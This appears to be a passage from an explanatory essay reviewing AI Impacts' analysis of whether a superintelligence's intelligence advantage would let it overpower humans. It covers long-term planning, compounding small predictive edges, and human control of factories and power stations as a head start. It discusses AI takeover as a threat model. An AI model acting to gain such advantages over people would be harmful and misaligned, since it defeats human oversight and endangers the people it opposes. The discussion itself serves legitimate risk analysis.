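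The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence gives less of an advantage when goals are long-term. AI Impacts reports their evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. If so, an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for the short-term tasks.

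AI Impacts finds this interesting but unconvincing. Long-term planning relies on rules of thumb, and finding good ones may take great skill. If chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma, the Swedish figures could reflect a trade-off between those qualities and intelligence. AI Impacts also points out that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

An advanced AI's advantage over people at prediction would probably differ from one field to another. Protein structures had many regularities that people couldn't use until AlphaFold found them, while the best human forecasters of world events have so far been about as accurate as the best AI systems. No one has a comparable measure of the abilities that would matter most in a conflict between people and an AI, such as military planning or inventing weapons.

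Even a small advantage can be decisive if it applies often enough. A side with a 52% chance of winning each contest has almost no edge in any one of them, but over 1,000 independent contests of equal importance, it has about an 89% chance of winning more than half. A superintelligence that was only slightly better at prediction could therefore come out well ahead in trading or a long series of negotiations, but its advantage would help little in a single decisive gamble.

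Resources can also make up for a lack of intelligence. In the board game Go, a much weaker player can beat a stronger one with enough extra stones at the start. People who doubt that an AI could take over sometimes argue that humans have a similar head start because humans control the factories, laboratories and power stations. Their opponents reply that people are giving AI systems more of these resources every year.
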